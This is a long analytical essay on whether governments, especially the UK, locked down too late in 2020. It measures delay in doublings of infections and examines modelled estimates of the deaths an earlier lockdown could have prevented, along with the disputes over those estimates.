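That last observation weakens the effect as evidence about institutions. If millions of frightened people chose to stay at home, some of the speed was due to them rather than their governments. One commenter argued that the effect appeared only because isolating yourself protects you as well as others, and that this would explain why most governments did so little in January and February. The same reaction may not occur when protecting everyone requires a sacrifice that doesn't protect the person making it.

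The post calls the response of most Western European governments slow and their preparation even worse, rather than presenting the effect as competence. It concludes that "advance planning and reasoning was as weak as we expected". Later events fit this description quite well. When British cases rose again in the autumn of 2020, only months after the first wave, the governments in London, Cardiff and Belfast again brought in restrictions too late, according to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report ‘In Brief’ summary*.

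### Sleepwalk bias

Stefan Schubert described a similar forecasting error in *Sleepwalk bias, self-defeating predictions and existential risk* (2016). He argued that people too often assume others will sleepwalk into a disaster, and underestimate how hard they will work to avoid it. His examples include Marx's expectation that ruling classes would fail to prevent revolution, and the fear that computers would fail at the turn of the millennium.

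Schubert suggests two causes: extending a trend is easier than working out how people will respond to it, and people confuse predictions with warnings, which describe what will happen if nobody acts. A frightening prediction may even prove wrong because it prompts people to prevent the disaster.

Commenters answered with examples of disasters that people failed to avert, such as the First World War, the Titanic and the financial crisis of 2008. Schubert replied that such cases do occur, but less often than people expect. Testing that claim would require a representative sample of past warnings, as another commenter noted, and nobody in the discussion had one.

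Prompted by the comments, Schubert listed conditions that make sleepwalking more likely:

- The disaster arrives too fast for anyone to react.
- It is uncertain or hard to observe.
- It is visible but not striking enough to displace more immediate concerns.
- Conflict or free-riding gets in the way of action.
- The problem is technically harder than it first seemed.

The list helps explain why the same governments could seem inattentive in February and alert in March. In February the danger was uncertain and, for most voters, far away. By mid-March Italian hospitals had made it vivid, and each country could impose a lockdown without waiting for the others. The bank rescue followed a similar course, with months of trouble and then a law in 18 days.

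### Beating expectations and being in time

Even if the UK lockdown surprised everyone who had doubted it was possible, it could still have come too late. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry described the response of the country's four governments as "too little, too late", and Neil Ferguson called the delay in locking down the "biggest mistake" of the pandemic (Times Higher Education's *Neil Ferguson* (2020)).

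The LessWrong post is consistent with this, since it defines the effect as a gap between predictions and events. Such a gap is a reason to expect more from institutions next time, but it does not show whether they will do enough, because that also depends on how fast the threat grows.

Another objection is that governments were fast at something relatively easy. A lockdown mostly requires people to stop doing things, and ordering that is easier than building something new. The historian Niall Ferguson (no relation to the epidemiologist Neil Ferguson) told spiked in *I fear we will learn the wrong lessons from Covid* (2021) that lockdowns were a last resort, "when all the right options had been missed". Many of those options required governments to create new capacity. The British inquiry found that limited testing and surveillance had left ministers unaware of how far the virus had spread,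 and Neil Ferguson said that the country scaled up its testing only "eventually".

Stopping an activity is not always faster than building something. The Montreal Protocol, which required people to stop making certain chemicals, came 13 years after the first scientific warning, while the United Kingdom approved a Covid-19 vaccine in December 2020, less than a year after the first report of the disease. Ordering a whole population to stay at home also affects far more people than phasing out a refrigerant, and it works only if most of them cooperate.

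Still, the vaccine took about nine months longer than the lockdown, and the ozone treaty was meant to last. A lockdown could be quick partly because it was temporary, so governments could leave difficult questions for later. According to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, all four UK governments imposed their lockdowns without a strategy for when or how to end them.

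## Speed measured in doublings of the threat

The United Kingdom locked down 53 days after WHO's declaration, long enough for a virus that doubles every three days to double 17 times. The same response time would be very quick against a threat that doubles every year. People who call the reaction slow usually count the delay in doublings rather than days because the threat was growing exponentially.

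A threat with doubling time T that grows unchecked during a delay t multiplies by

growth = 2^(t/T)

If new infections double every three days, a week's delay multiplies them by about 5 and two weeks' delay by about 25. If they double every six days, the factors are about 2.2 and 5. Halving the doubling time squares the factor, so an official who thinks infections double every six days when they double every three will expect a two-week delay to multiply them by about 5 instead of 25.

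The formula holds only while most people can still catch the virus and behave as they did before. Few countries came close to breaking the first condition in spring 2020, but people changed their behaviour early, so some of the delays did less harm than the formula implies.

### How fast the virus doubled

The first estimates of the doubling time were for Wuhan and were reassuringly long. *Early transmission dynamics in Wuhan, China, of novel coronavirus–infected pneumonia* (Li, Guan and colleagues, 2020) put it at 7.4 days, though the data were consistent with anything from 4.2 to 14 days. *Nowcasting and forecasting the potential domestic and international spread of the 2019-nCoV outbreak* (Wu, Leung and Leung, 2020) estimated 6.4 days from cases that travellers had carried out of the city.

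European data from March gave a much shorter doubling time. Pellis and colleagues fitted growth curves to confirmed cases, in most countries over the nine days after the 25th case. They consistently found doubling times of about three days or less before restrictions began. Confirmed cases are an imperfect guide because more testing finds more of them, but missing a constant share of infections does not change the doubling time. In Italy, hospital and intensive care numbers also grew about as fast as confirmed cases.

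In *Can the COVID-19 epidemic be controlled on the basis of daily test reports?*, Casella (2020) fitted a simple epidemic model to four national outbreaks and estimated initial doubling times of 2.5 days for China, 2.6 for Italy, 2.8 for France and 3.4 for the United Kingdom. He tuned the model by hand, so these estimates are not precise to a tenth of a day. In a witness statement to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, a modeller from Imperial College London put the British figure for mid-March at 3.7 to 4.2 days. The table shows what each estimate implies for a delay.

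| Estimate | Doubling time (days) | Growth in one week | Growth in two weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wuhan, Li and colleagues | 7.4 | × 1.9 | × 3.7 |
| Wuhan, Wu and colleagues | 6.4 | × 2.1 | × 4.6 |
| UK, Imperial modeller in hindsight | 3.7–4.2 | × 3.2–3.7 | × 10–14 |
| UK, Casella | 3.4 | × 4.2 | × 17 |
| European countries, Pellis and colleagues | about 3 | × 5.0 | × 25 |
| Italy, Casella | 2.6 | × 6.5 | × 42 |

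### The British advisers' working figure

The British government took its scientific advice from SAGE, the Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies. On 16 March SAGE thought that cases might be doubling every five to six days, according to the minutes of the *Sixteenth SAGE meeting on Wuhan Coronavirus*. Two days later it still considered five to seven days reasonable (*SAGE 17 minutes* (2020)). On 20 March the government's modelling committee, SPI-M-O, estimated that intensive care cases were doubling every three to five days, which was the first official estimate of a shorter doubling time (*Consensus view on Covid-19* (2020)). SAGE estimated three to four days for these cases on 23 March, the day of the lockdown (*SAGE 18 minutes* (2020)).

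Overestimating the doubling time made the advisers think they had more time than they did. HuffPost's *The UK Was Never Four Weeks Behind Italy* traces the belief that Britain was four to five weeks behind Italy to an assumed doubling time of six days. At that rate, four to five weeks is about five doublings, which take only 15 days at three days each. Britain locked down 14 days after Italy, so on the shorter figure it acted at about the same stage of its epidemic as Italy had, rather than two or three weeks earlier.

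A similar mistake affected the forecast for London's hospitals. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023) published extracts from a paper that Chris Whitty, the chief medical officer, sent the prime minister on 18 March. London then had 800 intensive care beds, and COVID-19 patients occupied just over 100 of them, so about three doublings would fill the rest. Whitty assumed that the number of patients would double every five to six days and concluded that the beds would be full in 15 days. At the Imperial modeller's later figure, they would have filled in 11 to 13 days. If the number had doubled every three days, they would have filled in nine.

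The advisers do not dispute the error or its direction, but when they noticed it is contested. Patrick Vallance, the government's chief scientific adviser, testified that data from 13 March and the following weekend had shown the epidemic was larger and spreading faster than anyone expected. The climate scientist James Annan objected in a letter to the inquiry, which he posted on the blog julesandjames (2023), citing SAGE's own minutes, in which the doubling time stayed at five days or more until the following week.

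Vallance seems to be right about the size of the epidemic and Annan about its speed. On 13 March SAGE realised that its data were five to seven days old and that it had therefore underestimated the number of cases in the country. But it still expected "broadly the same epidemic trajectory and time to peak" (*SAGE 15 minutes* (2020)). The correction for old data also depends on the doubling time. Figures six days out of date are too low by a factor of two if cases double every six days, and by a factor of four if they double every three.

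Part of the delay came from caution. According to the Imperial modeller, the advisory groups wanted comparable estimates from several independent teams before they confirmed a finding, which sometimes delayed results that mattered for policy. A week of checking is worthwhile in most fields, but the epidemic could grow fourfold in that time.

### Philadelphia and St Louis, 1918

Epidemiologists had measured delay in doublings well before 2020. Hatchett, Mecher and Lipsitch (2007), in *Public health interventions and epidemic intensity during the 1918 influenza pandemic*, compared two American cities. Philadelphia reported its first civilian cases on 17 September 1918, allowed a citywide parade on 28 September, and closed schools and banned gatherings on 3 October, 16 days after the first report. St Louis reported its first civilian cases on 5 October and, by their dates, acted two days later,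 on 7 October. Hatchett et al. described the 14-day difference in response time as roughly three to five doubling times of an influenza epidemic.

*Transmissibility of 1918 pandemic influenza* (Mills, Robins and Lipsitch, 2004) put the doubling time at about three days, so converting 14 days to 4.7 doublings is sound. The dates are a little less certain. According to the Influenza Archive, the closures in St Louis took effect on 8 October and the schools shut on 9 October, which shortens the gap by a day or two but still leaves at least four doublings.

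The choice of starting point matters far more. Markel and colleagues used earlier dates for the first cases in both cities, which makes the gap 22 days, or more than seven doublings and a factor of about 160. Counting from their death threshold instead gives a gap of seven days, or a little over two doublings and a factor of 5. Measuring in doublings makes the choice of starting point a bigger problem than measuring in days does, because an error of a few days in the start becomes a severalfold error in the result.

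Hatchett and colleagues also give peak death rates, which offer a rough check. Philadelphia had 257 excess deaths per 100,000 people in its worst week, and St Louis had 31 in its worst week while its measures were in force. The ratio is about 8, or three doublings, which is at the low end of their range. Over the whole autumn, Philadelphia's death rate was only about twice that of St Louis, where deaths rose again after the city relaxed its measures. The comparison also covers only two cities, and they show the contrast unusually clearly.

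### What a delay decides

A lockdown that pushes R below 1 ends an epidemic's growth whenever it begins, so the delay determines the height of the peak.

SAGE estimated on 16 March, with great uncertainty, that the United Kingdom had 5,000 to 10,000 new cases a day, nearly all of them unrecorded. The government had just advised people to avoid pubs and theatres, and Casella estimates that the doubling time then lengthened from 3.4 days to 5.8. At the slower rate, new cases would have multiplied by 2.3 in the week before the lockdown, to between 12,000 and 23,000 a day. At the earlier rate, they would have multiplied by 4.2, to between 21,000 and 42,000. Wood's reconstruction, in which fatal infections were already falling before the lockdown, implies a smaller increase than either.

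The simplest version of the case for "slow" has a weakness. It counts doublings during the delay using the growth rate of an epidemic that nobody is reacting to, although people were reacting for much of that time. Casella's model also requires growth to have slowed in France and China before their lockdowns, and he found no official measure that explained the slowdown.

A high peak also takes longer to undo, because infections fall more slowly under a lockdown than they rise without one. Suppose, as in the earlier example of a town, that each infected person passes the virus on after about five days. The time infections take to halve is then

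halving time = 5 days × ln 2 / −ln R

European lockdowns brought R down to between 0.6 and 0.8, at which infections halve in about 7 to 16 days. If infections double every three days, a week's delay adds 2.3 doublings, which take between 16 and 36 more days of lockdown to undo. So if a lockdown turns out to be needed, waiting a week to find out is a poor way to spare the economy. Researchers have tried to estimate with models how many deaths such a delay caused.

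### Acting on old data

Casella, a control engineer at the Polytechnic University of Milan, asked whether anyone could control an epidemic using test results that were more than a week out of date.

His model follows people from infection through infectiousness to recovery, and adds a delay before each case appears in the reports. The best-fitting delay was 9 days in Italy, 10 in the United Kingdom, and 12 in France and China. He then examined two strategies.

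Under suppression, a government waits until reported active cases reach some alarming level and then imposes measures strong enough to push R below 1. This works, but the number of active cases goes on rising long after the order, partly because of the reporting delay and partly because patients take about a month to recover. At their peak, active cases reached 8 times the level at lockdown in Italy's outbreak and 10 times in France's. A government that wants to stay within its hospital capacity must therefore act at or below

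trigger = intensive care beds / (share of cases needing intensive care × M)

where M is that multiple. About 4 percent of active cases in Italy needed intensive care. A region with 800 beds might think itself safe up to 20,000 active cases, since 4 percent of 20,000 is 800. With an M of 8 it has to act at 2,500. Casella suspected that politicians without training in mathematical modelling would overlook M until it was too late.

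Under mitigation, a government lets the epidemic run at a controlled level and tightens or loosens the rules as the reports come in. The difficulty resembles adjusting a shower when the water takes a minute to respond: by the time a correction arrives, the temperature has already moved on. With an exponentially growing epidemic it has also moved on by a multiple. Casella derived an approximate condition for this kind of steering to be reliable:

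total delay / doubling time < 0.225

This strategy requires the total delay to be less than a quarter of the doubling time. Italy's delay was 9 days, even without the two to four days needed to decide on a change and carry it out, so the doubling time would have had to be at least 40 days. The actual doubling times just before the lockdowns were 4.3 to 5.8 days, about half the delay. In practice, the requirement limits the strategy to an R below about 1.1, and halving the delay would raise that limit only to 1.2.

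Casella's result applies to one class of carefully designed controllers, and he says that no theorem extends it to every policy. Still, SAGE faced the same difficulty. On 18 March it noted that reliable data on the effect of existing measures were two to three weeks away, too late to help decide on further measures, which would work better if introduced early.

The condition also helps explain a pattern in *Coronavirus as a test-run for X-risks*, the LessWrong post that compared people's reactions to a thermostat holding R near 1. When R is close to 1, the doubling time is very long, so even old data is good enough to act on. In early March R was well above 1, and a government that waited for its data to justify each step was bound to fall behind.

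### The condition for being in time

These calculations suggest a benchmark that owes nothing to how institutions usually behave. Suppose a signal appears when the threat has size S, and irreversible harm begins at size H. The number of doublings between them is

K = log₂(H / S)

After a reaction time t the threat has grown to S × 2^(t/T). It stays below H only if 2^(t/T) is less than 2^K, and therefore only if

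t < K × T

A reaction is in time if it takes less than K doubling times. The reaction time here runs until growth stops, so it includes both the time spent deciding and the wait for a measure to take effect.

For London on 18 March, K was about 3. With Whitty's doubling time of at least five days, K × T was 15 days. But SPI-M-O expected any new measure to take two to three weeks to affect intensive care admissions. Even with that optimistic doubling time, the government had at most one day left to decide, and if the doubling time was four days or less, the deadline had already passed. SPI-M-O came close to the same conclusion on 20 March, when it thought London would very likely run out of capacity by the end of the month even if the government acted that day.

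Rearranging the condition gives the latest point at which London could have acted. The table shows the number of COVID-19 patients in intensive care at that point, assuming 800 beds and growth at a constant rate until the measure takes effect.

| Doubling time | Measure takes two weeks to work | Measure takes three weeks to work |
|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 31 patients | 6 patients |
| 4 days | 71 patients | 21 patients |
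| 5 days | 115 patients | 44 patients |
| 6 days | 159 patients | 71 patients |

With just over 100 patients, London might have seemed to still have time to act, but only to someone who assumed a doubling time of five or six days and a short lag. With a doubling time of three days, London needed to act when at most a few dozen people were in intensive care, and few politicians would find that an obvious moment to close a city of nine million.

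London did not run out of intensive care capacity. The advice of 16 March had probably raised T by slowing the epidemic before the lockdown, and the health service was raising K by adding beds. By 21 March Vallance was telling ministers that London was about 3.5 doublings from the critical point, slightly more than Whitty's figure three days earlier, although the number of patients had risen. He expected the beds to run out in 15 days, or nine at worst.

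Extra beds gain little time, however. Each doubling of capacity adds one to K and so gains a single doubling time, or three days at the rate Pellis and colleagues found. The health service was aiming for some 3,100 ventilated beds in London, nearly four times the original 800, which would have gained about six days.

Care was getting worse well before all 800 beds were full. The head of NHS England told ministers on 23 March that London's units, which normally had one member of staff for each patient, were stretching to one for every eight. The condition suits a harm with a clear threshold, but when every infection adds harm, no reaction is fully in time. It is then more useful to ask how much harm each further doubling adds.

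### The same governments against another virus

Because T is a property of the threat, the same reaction can be early or late depending on the threat. The LessWrong post argues that the response would have worked perfectly if R without any measures had been 1.5 to 2, even though governments had been sleepwalking three weeks earlier, and would have been clearly inadequate if R had been 8.

If five days pass between one infection and the next, the doubling time is 5 × ln 2 / ln R days, where R is the average number of people each case infects. An R of 3 gives 3.2 days, which is about the doubling time that Pellis and colleagues measured.

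| R without measures | Doubling time | Growth during two weeks' delay | Time for three doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 8.5 days | × 3 | 26 days |
| 3 | 3.2 days | × 22 | 9 days |
| 8 | 1.7 days | × 340 | 5 days |

At an R of 1.5, London would have had 26 days instead of nine, enough to cover even a three-week lag and leave some time for a decision. Ministers who held the same meetings on the same dates might now be considered prudent.

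The case of R = 8 involves the strength of the lockdowns as well as their speed, because a higher R makes the epidemic double faster and also means that transmission must fall further to stop it. In Casella's estimates, the lockdowns and the behaviour that went with them cut transmission to 27 percent of its original level in the United Kingdom, 20 percent in Italy and 16 percent in China. Applied to an R of 8, even the Chinese reduction leaves R at about 1.3, and the epidemic keeps growing. With measures of that strength, those governments would have failed to stop it however early they acted.

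We can isolate the effect of speed better by keeping R at 3 and halving the time between infections to two and a half days. The same lockdowns would still push R below 1, but infections would double every 1.6 days before they began, and a fortnight's delay would multiply infections by about 470. The reaction of March 2020 would then have been disastrously late, although only the time between infections had changed.

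So "slow" in this sense describes an institution's reaction relative to a particular threat, and a government has no fixed speed in doublings. The verdict on its reaction to one threat applies to another only to a limited extent, unless we know the new threat's doubling time and how many doublings the warning leaves.

### Growth before the virus arrived

Counting doublings from 31 December makes governments look slower than they were, because it includes growth that had not happened in their countries. The United Kingdom locked down 83 days after that date, which is almost 28 doublings at three days each. Starting from the 27 cases in Wuhan's first statement, 28 doublings would produce about seven billion infections, close to the world's population.

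The objection is right, and the local epidemic is a fairer measure. If we count from each country's 500th known case, the charge of slowness fits Italy much better than India or South Africa, regardless of the dates on which they locked down.

But some of the growth abroad in the weeks before the virus arrived did carry over into the local epidemic, because as epidemics abroad grew, more infected travellers arrived. By 23 March, SAGE knew from genome sequencing that the virus had entered the United Kingdom from different parts of the world. A country that starts with 1,000 imported infections is about ten doublings ahead of one that starts with a single case, or about a month ahead at three days per doubling.

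Governments could also have used those weeks to prepare to detect local epidemics sooner. In mid-March the United Kingdom could run about 6,000 tests a day and hoped to reach 25,000. A country that first notices its epidemic at 100 infections has six more doublings in which to act than one that notices at 6,400, or 18 days at the European rate. In January, governments had no domestic growth to stop, but they could have raised K by improving early detection.

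## What a week of delay cost

Counting doublings shows how far the epidemic grew while governments hesitated, but many people who call the lockdowns late mean that some of those who died would have lived if the order had come sooner. Nobody can observe how many, so every figure comes from a counterfactual estimate, which is a model's calculation of what would have happened if the order had come on another date.

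The most influential figure is for England. In November 2025 the UK Covid-19 Inquiry concluded that the lockdown should have come a week earlier, and that this would have reduced deaths in the first wave, up to 1 July 2020, by about 23,000, or 48 percent.

### How the estimates work

Researchers usually proceed in four steps:

1. They build a model in which each day's new infections depend on recent infections and on R.
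2. They adjust the model, including the path of R over time, until its deaths match the recorded deaths.
3. They move the fall in R to an earlier or later date and leave everything else as it was.
4. They run the model again and compare the totals.

A study of one Chinese province, *The COVID-19 outbreak in Sichuan, China*, applies the method to cases instead of deaths, with one central equation:

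expected new cases on day t = R(t) × [φ(1) × C(t − 1) + φ(2) × C(t − 2) + …]

C(t − 1) is the number of new cases one day earlier, C(t − 2) the number two days earlier, and so on. The weight φ(s) is the share of a person's onward infections that happen s days after their own. R(t) keeps its initial value until the measures begin, then falls in a straight line over one week and stays at its new level. To estimate the effect of an earlier start, the researchers move this decline to an earlier date and recalculate.

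A small change in timing affects the whole wave. In the earlier example of a town where infections double every five days, if R falls five days sooner, all later infections are roughly halved, because the decline starts from a peak half as high.

The main assumption is that R would have fallen just as far and as quickly if the government had acted sooner. But people would have seen fewer deaths by then and might have been less willing to stay at home. Researchers also have to decide which action to shift in time. *Better strategies for containing COVID-19 pandemic* dates firm action in the United Kingdom from 20 March, when schools and public facilities began to close, and shifts the fall in R by five days in either direction. Other studies shift the lockdown of 23 March, the advice of 16 March, or both.

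### The model behind the 23,000

The inquiry took its figure from work by Neil Ferguson's group at Imperial College London. In *Key epidemiological drivers and impact of interventions in the 2020 SARS-CoV-2 epidemic*, Knock, Whittles and colleagues (2021) modelled each of England's seven health service regions separately, from the arrival of the virus to 2 December 2020. Their model divides people by age and distinguishes care homes, hospitals and the wider community. They fitted it to deaths, hospital admissions, occupied beds, virus tests and antibody surveys, so that errors in one kind of data would matter less.

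They estimate that R was 2.8 before any measures and 0.68 in mid-April, halfway through the lockdown. The model gives 48,600 deaths by 1 July with the actual dates and 25,600 with a lockdown one week earlier. The 95 percent credible interval for the lower figure is 15,900 to 38,400, which means the true value has a 95 percent probability of being in that range if the model is right. If we take the 48,600 as fixed, the earlier lockdown would have prevented about 10,000 to 33,000 deaths.

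Starting the lockdown a week earlier would have saved more lives than extending it by two weeks, which would have prevented an estimated 8,300 deaths by 2 December. By May there were far fewer infections left to prevent, and they were no longer growing exponentially.

The inquiry's executive summary said that modelling "has established" the reduction of 48 percent. In February 2026 the UK's Office for Statistics Regulation warned, in *Presentation of modelling in the Module 2 report*, that this wording overstated the certainty of the figure. A credible interval covers only part of the uncertainty, because it is calculated as if the model's assumptions were correct.

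The regulator also found that the summary had not described the figure quite accurately. Ferguson confirmed that the model brought forward by a week both the lockdown and the voluntary measures announced on 16 March. The 23,000 figure therefore applies to an England that received advice on 9 March and locked down on 16 March, not one that locked down on 16 March with no earlier advice.

The inquiry's secretary replied the same day in a letter also titled *Presentation of modelling in the Module 2 report* (Connah, 2026). He accepted that "established" was too definitive and noted that the main report says only that an earlier lockdown "could have" had this effect. But he stood by the finding that locking down earlier would have saved many thousands of lives, saying that it rested on all the evidence the inquiry had heard.

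### Other estimates

A separate model of England, in *Estimating the effects of lockdown timing on COVID-19 cases and deaths*, gives a larger effect. It also moves the distancing advice and the lockdown together. Introducing both one week earlier would have cut laboratory-confirmed cases up to 1 June by 74 percent, from about 158,000 to 41,000, and introducing both two weeks earlier would have cut them by 93 percent.

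That is close to the result of a simple calculation. An Imperial modeller gave the UK Covid-19 Inquiry a doubling time of about four days. At that rate, moving every measure a week earlier should shrink the epidemic by around 70 percent. Knock and colleagues estimate a smaller reduction in deaths, at just under half. Care homes may explain part of the difference, because they accounted for an estimated 28 percent of deaths and infections in them kept rising after the lockdown had brought R below 1 in the community.

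Pei, Kandula and Shaman (2020) built a model of the US epidemic from county-level case counts and data on people's movements. They estimated that the same measures one week earlier would have averted 55 percent of the deaths reported by early May, with a 95 percent interval of 46 to 62 percent. The Alliance for Pandemic Preparedness' *Differential Effects of Intervention Timing on COVID-19 Spread in the United States* (2020) gives the corresponding figure for reported infections as 62 percent.

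Johns Hopkins reviewers criticised *Differential Effects of Intervention Timing on COVID-19 Spread in the United States* for lumping all the measures together and thought its results applied mostly to densely populated areas. The study's estimate also assumes that every state acted, and some 330 million people became cautious, a week earlier. It measures the harm the delay did across the country, but no single government could have prevented all of it.

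### Deaths prevented or deaths postponed

The figure of 23,000 covers only the first wave. The BBC's *UK did 'too little, too late', leading to thousands more Covid deaths* points out that the inquiry did not suggest the United Kingdom's death toll for the whole pandemic, about 227,000, would have been lower. Knock and colleagues note that an earlier lockdown could have led to a larger second wave unless the government had also brought forward its autumn measures.

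A milder first wave in spring 2020 would have left more people to infect in the autumn. During England's second lockdown, in November 2020, R was about 0.88. Without the immunity that people had acquired in the first wave, it would have been about 1.05, and the epidemic would have kept growing.

Some of the 23,000 would probably have caught the virus later anyway, but they would have had a better chance of surviving it. Knock and colleagues estimate that the share of infected people who died fell from 1.00 percent at the start of the first wave to 0.79 percent by its end, as treatment improved and hospitals came under less strain. Vaccination then began in December.

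### Late and effective at once

Knock and colleagues also estimated what would have happened if England had waited another week.

| Start of lockdown | Estimated deaths in England by 1 July 2020 | 95 percent credible interval |
|---|---|---|
| 16 March | 25,600 | 15,900–38,400 |
| 23 March (actual) | 48,600 | |
| 30 March | 132,800 | 91,900–180,700 |

The lockdown was late but still effective. Starting it on 16 March would have saved 23,000 more lives, while waiting until 30 March would have led to about 84,000 more deaths than the actual date did.

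A further week of delay would have raised deaths by 117 percent in London and by 248 percent in the North East and Yorkshire. The epidemic had started about two weeks earlier in London and the South East than in the rest of the country, so a single national lockdown date fell at different stages of the epidemic in different regions.

Flaxman and colleagues made a more extreme comparison in *Estimating the effects of non-pharmaceutical interventions on COVID-19 in Europe* (2020). They fitted a model to deaths in 11 European countries, then ran it again with R held at its starting level, as if nobody had responded to the virus. The difference was about 3.1 million deaths by 4 May 2020, some 470,000 of them in the United Kingdom.

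The 3.1 million figure is an estimate of how much the response achieved, and it is very little evidence of whether governments acted fast enough. A country could lock down a week late, lose thousands of lives as a result, and still avert hundreds of thousands of deaths compared with doing nothing.

The figure is also too high as a forecast of what would have happened without government action. As deaths rose into the hundreds of thousands, people would have stayed at home even without a legal order, and Flaxman and colleagues acknowledged that R would have fallen somewhat anyway. The same problem affects the estimate for 30 March, though less severely because the extra delay is only a week.

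The inquiry rejected the criticism that the governments were wrong to lock down on 23 March, since they had received clear advice that the alternative was an unacceptable loss of life. In the *Module 2 Report*, its chair, Hallett, said that the governments "had no choice by then" and blamed their earlier failures for that.

### Earlier advice instead of an earlier lockdown

The inquiry's other main finding on timing was that the lockdown might have been shorter or unnecessary if the measures of 16 March had come sooner. Hallett argued that ministers would at least have had time to see whether these milder measures were working.

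One difficulty with this finding is how long it would have taken to tell whether the measures were working. SAGE estimated that reliable data would take two to three weeks, so advice issued on 9 March would barely have produced a clear answer by 23 March, if at all. But the epidemic would have been about a third of the size, giving the government roughly another week before hospitals reached the same point.

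Scotland offers some evidence from the autumn of 2020, when its government responded quickly to local outbreaks with strict local measures. Cases grew more slowly than in the rest of the United Kingdom, and Scotland avoided the nationwide lockdown that England imposed in November. This is only one example, and testing was much better by then than in March.

The inquiry says that it does not advocate lockdowns, yet regrets that one did not come sooner. A critic in UnHerd (2025) found this contradictory. The positions are compatible, because a government can be at fault both for letting an epidemic grow until only a lockdown will stop it and for then waiting a week to impose one. The regulator's correction brings these two findings closer together, because earlier advice accounts for part of the 23,000.

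### Were infections already falling?

The statistician Simon Wood poses the most serious challenge to the figure. He reconstructed infections from daily deaths and found that fatal infections were declining before the lockdown. If that is right, the lockdown order did not start the decline, and changing its date would have mattered less.

Knock and colleagues used the Imperial model to conclude that only full lockdowns brought R below 1, and that R was still well above 1 in every region just before 23 March. In *Was R < 1 before the English lockdowns?*, Wood and Wit (2021) rebuilt the model, which has 684 states per region even in its simplest version, to see how far this conclusion depended on its assumptions.

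As with Flaxman and colleagues' model, the results depended heavily on the assumption about when R could change. Knock and colleagues described transmission as a series of straight lines that could change slope only on the dates of important policy changes. Wood and Wit replaced the lines with a smooth curve that could bend at any time. They also changed the average delays from infection to symptoms and from symptoms to hospital to match the studies the Imperial group had cited. In the new version, R had probably fallen below 1 some days before the March lockdown, and again before the November one.

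They concluded that the Imperial model was not a sound basis for estimating how many people would have died under different lockdown dates. They also concluded that other measures had probably done more than Knock and colleagues allowed, but not that lockdowns had no effect.

In reply, Knock and colleagues point out that other British studies also found that only national lockdowns reliably brought R below 1, although studies that rely on the same assumption can make the same error. Fitting a smooth curve can also make a sudden fall in R appear too early, a bias like the one in Wood's earlier reconstruction. Wood and Wit let the smoothness of their curve vary over time to limit this problem, but the delay from infection to death varies between patients by much more than the few days in dispute.

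It is hard to say which side is right about the exact day, but the dispute makes the 23,000 figure a poor estimate of what the legal order alone would have achieved if imposed a week earlier.

Johnston (2026) reports in *Covid inquiry under fire after claim 23,000 lives could have been saved* that two other critics, Carl Heneghan and Tom Jefferson, also objected that the model mixes earlier legal restrictions with earlier voluntary change. Ferguson's answer to the regulator supports this objection, at least with regard to the official advice. But they were wrong to say that the modelling had not appeared in a scientific journal, since *Science Translational Medicine* published it in July 2021.

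### The meta-analysis that found small effects

Some economists doubt that lockdowns prevented many deaths. Herby, Jonung and Hanke (2022), in *A Literature Review and Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Lockdowns on COVID-19 Mortality*, pooled studies that compared places with stricter and looser rules. They found that the average lockdown in Europe and the United States in spring 2020 reduced COVID-19 deaths by just over 3 percent. In England's first wave, a reduction of that size would have saved about 1,500 lives.

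This estimate need not conflict with the 23,000, because the two figures measure different things. Herby and colleagues compared lockdowns with a policy of recommendations, such as Sweden's, rather than with inaction. If people respond well to advice, we should expect compulsion to add little. Herby and colleagues also counted any compulsory measure as a lockdown, not only orders to stay at home, and left out studies that looked only at timing. We can therefore learn almost nothing from their result about the effect of a week's delay.

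Comparisons between countries may also understate the effect. Governments with worse outbreaks often imposed stricter rules, which can make strict rules look useless or even harmful. Most governments tightened their restrictions in the same two weeks of March, so the studies had few countries with loose rules to compare. Two countries with identical rules could be at very different stages of their epidemics when the rules began, and a comparison of strictness alone would not account for that difference.

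These points do not show that the true effect was large. Herby and colleagues excluded models like Imperial's for a good reason. If a model allows R to change only when the government acts, it will attribute every change in R to government action.

### If voluntary caution did much of the work

The table gives a simple calculation of how many infections an earlier response would have prevented over the whole wave, depending on how far R had already fallen between the advice of 16 March and the lockdown. It assumes that infections doubled every four days until the advice, that the lockdown brought R down to 0.7, and that people passed the virus on about five days after catching it.

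| R between 16 and 23 March | Only the lockdown comes a week earlier | Advice and lockdown both come a week earlier |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 50 percent fewer | 70 percent fewer |
| 1.0 | 26 percent fewer | 70 percent fewer |
| 0.8 | 10 percent fewer | 70 percent fewer |
| 0.7 | no change | 70 percent fewer |

If R was still 1.5 after the advice, bringing forward the lockdown alone prevents half of infections. If people had already cut their contacts enough to bring R down to 0.8, which Wood's work suggests is possible, the earlier lockdown prevents only a tenth. In the bottom row, the lockdown has no further effect, which is close to what Herby and colleagues found.

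The right-hand column stays the same throughout because its figures come from shifting the date of the whole fall in R, whatever caused it. So even if voluntary caution caused nearly all of the fall, a week's delay was still very harmful. In that case, the delay that mattered was in changing people's behaviour, and a government could have shortened it by giving advice earlier or being franker about the danger.

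That conclusion assumes that people would have responded to advice on 9 March as they did a week later. England had recorded its first death only on 5 March, and much of the later caution may have come from watching the numbers rise. *Estimating the effect of self-protection on transmission dynamics of SARS-CoV-2 in Germany*, a 2021 study, models this reaction by multiplying transmission by one factor for official measures and another for self-protection, which depends on the number of patients in intensive care. When the researchers remove the official measures, self-protection still responds to the resulting number of intensive care patients.

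If people in England behaved this way, a government that acted early could have relied less on fear to change what they did. A legal order on 23 March may have added little to what people were already doing. On 9 March, when hospitals were still quiet, an order might have been the only way to get them to do it.

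## Whether governments could and should have acted earlier

A week's delay may have caused thousands of deaths in England, but it is fair to call the government too slow only if it knew enough to act sooner, was able to, and had good reason to think that doing so would do more good than harm.

### What was known by the end of January

On 24 January 2020, the day after Wuhan locked down, The Lancet published the first detailed description of patients with the new disease. It covered 41 people in Wuhan hospitals, of whom 32 percent needed intensive care and 15 percent died, according to *The Novel Coronavirus*, an early review of the research. A week later it published the forecast by Wu and colleagues, who estimated that about 76,000 people in and around Wuhan had caught the virus by 25 January. Four days after that date, China had confirmed only about 6,000 cases. Wu and colleagues warned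 that large cities abroad with close transport links to China could also become centres of the epidemic unless substantial measures began immediately.

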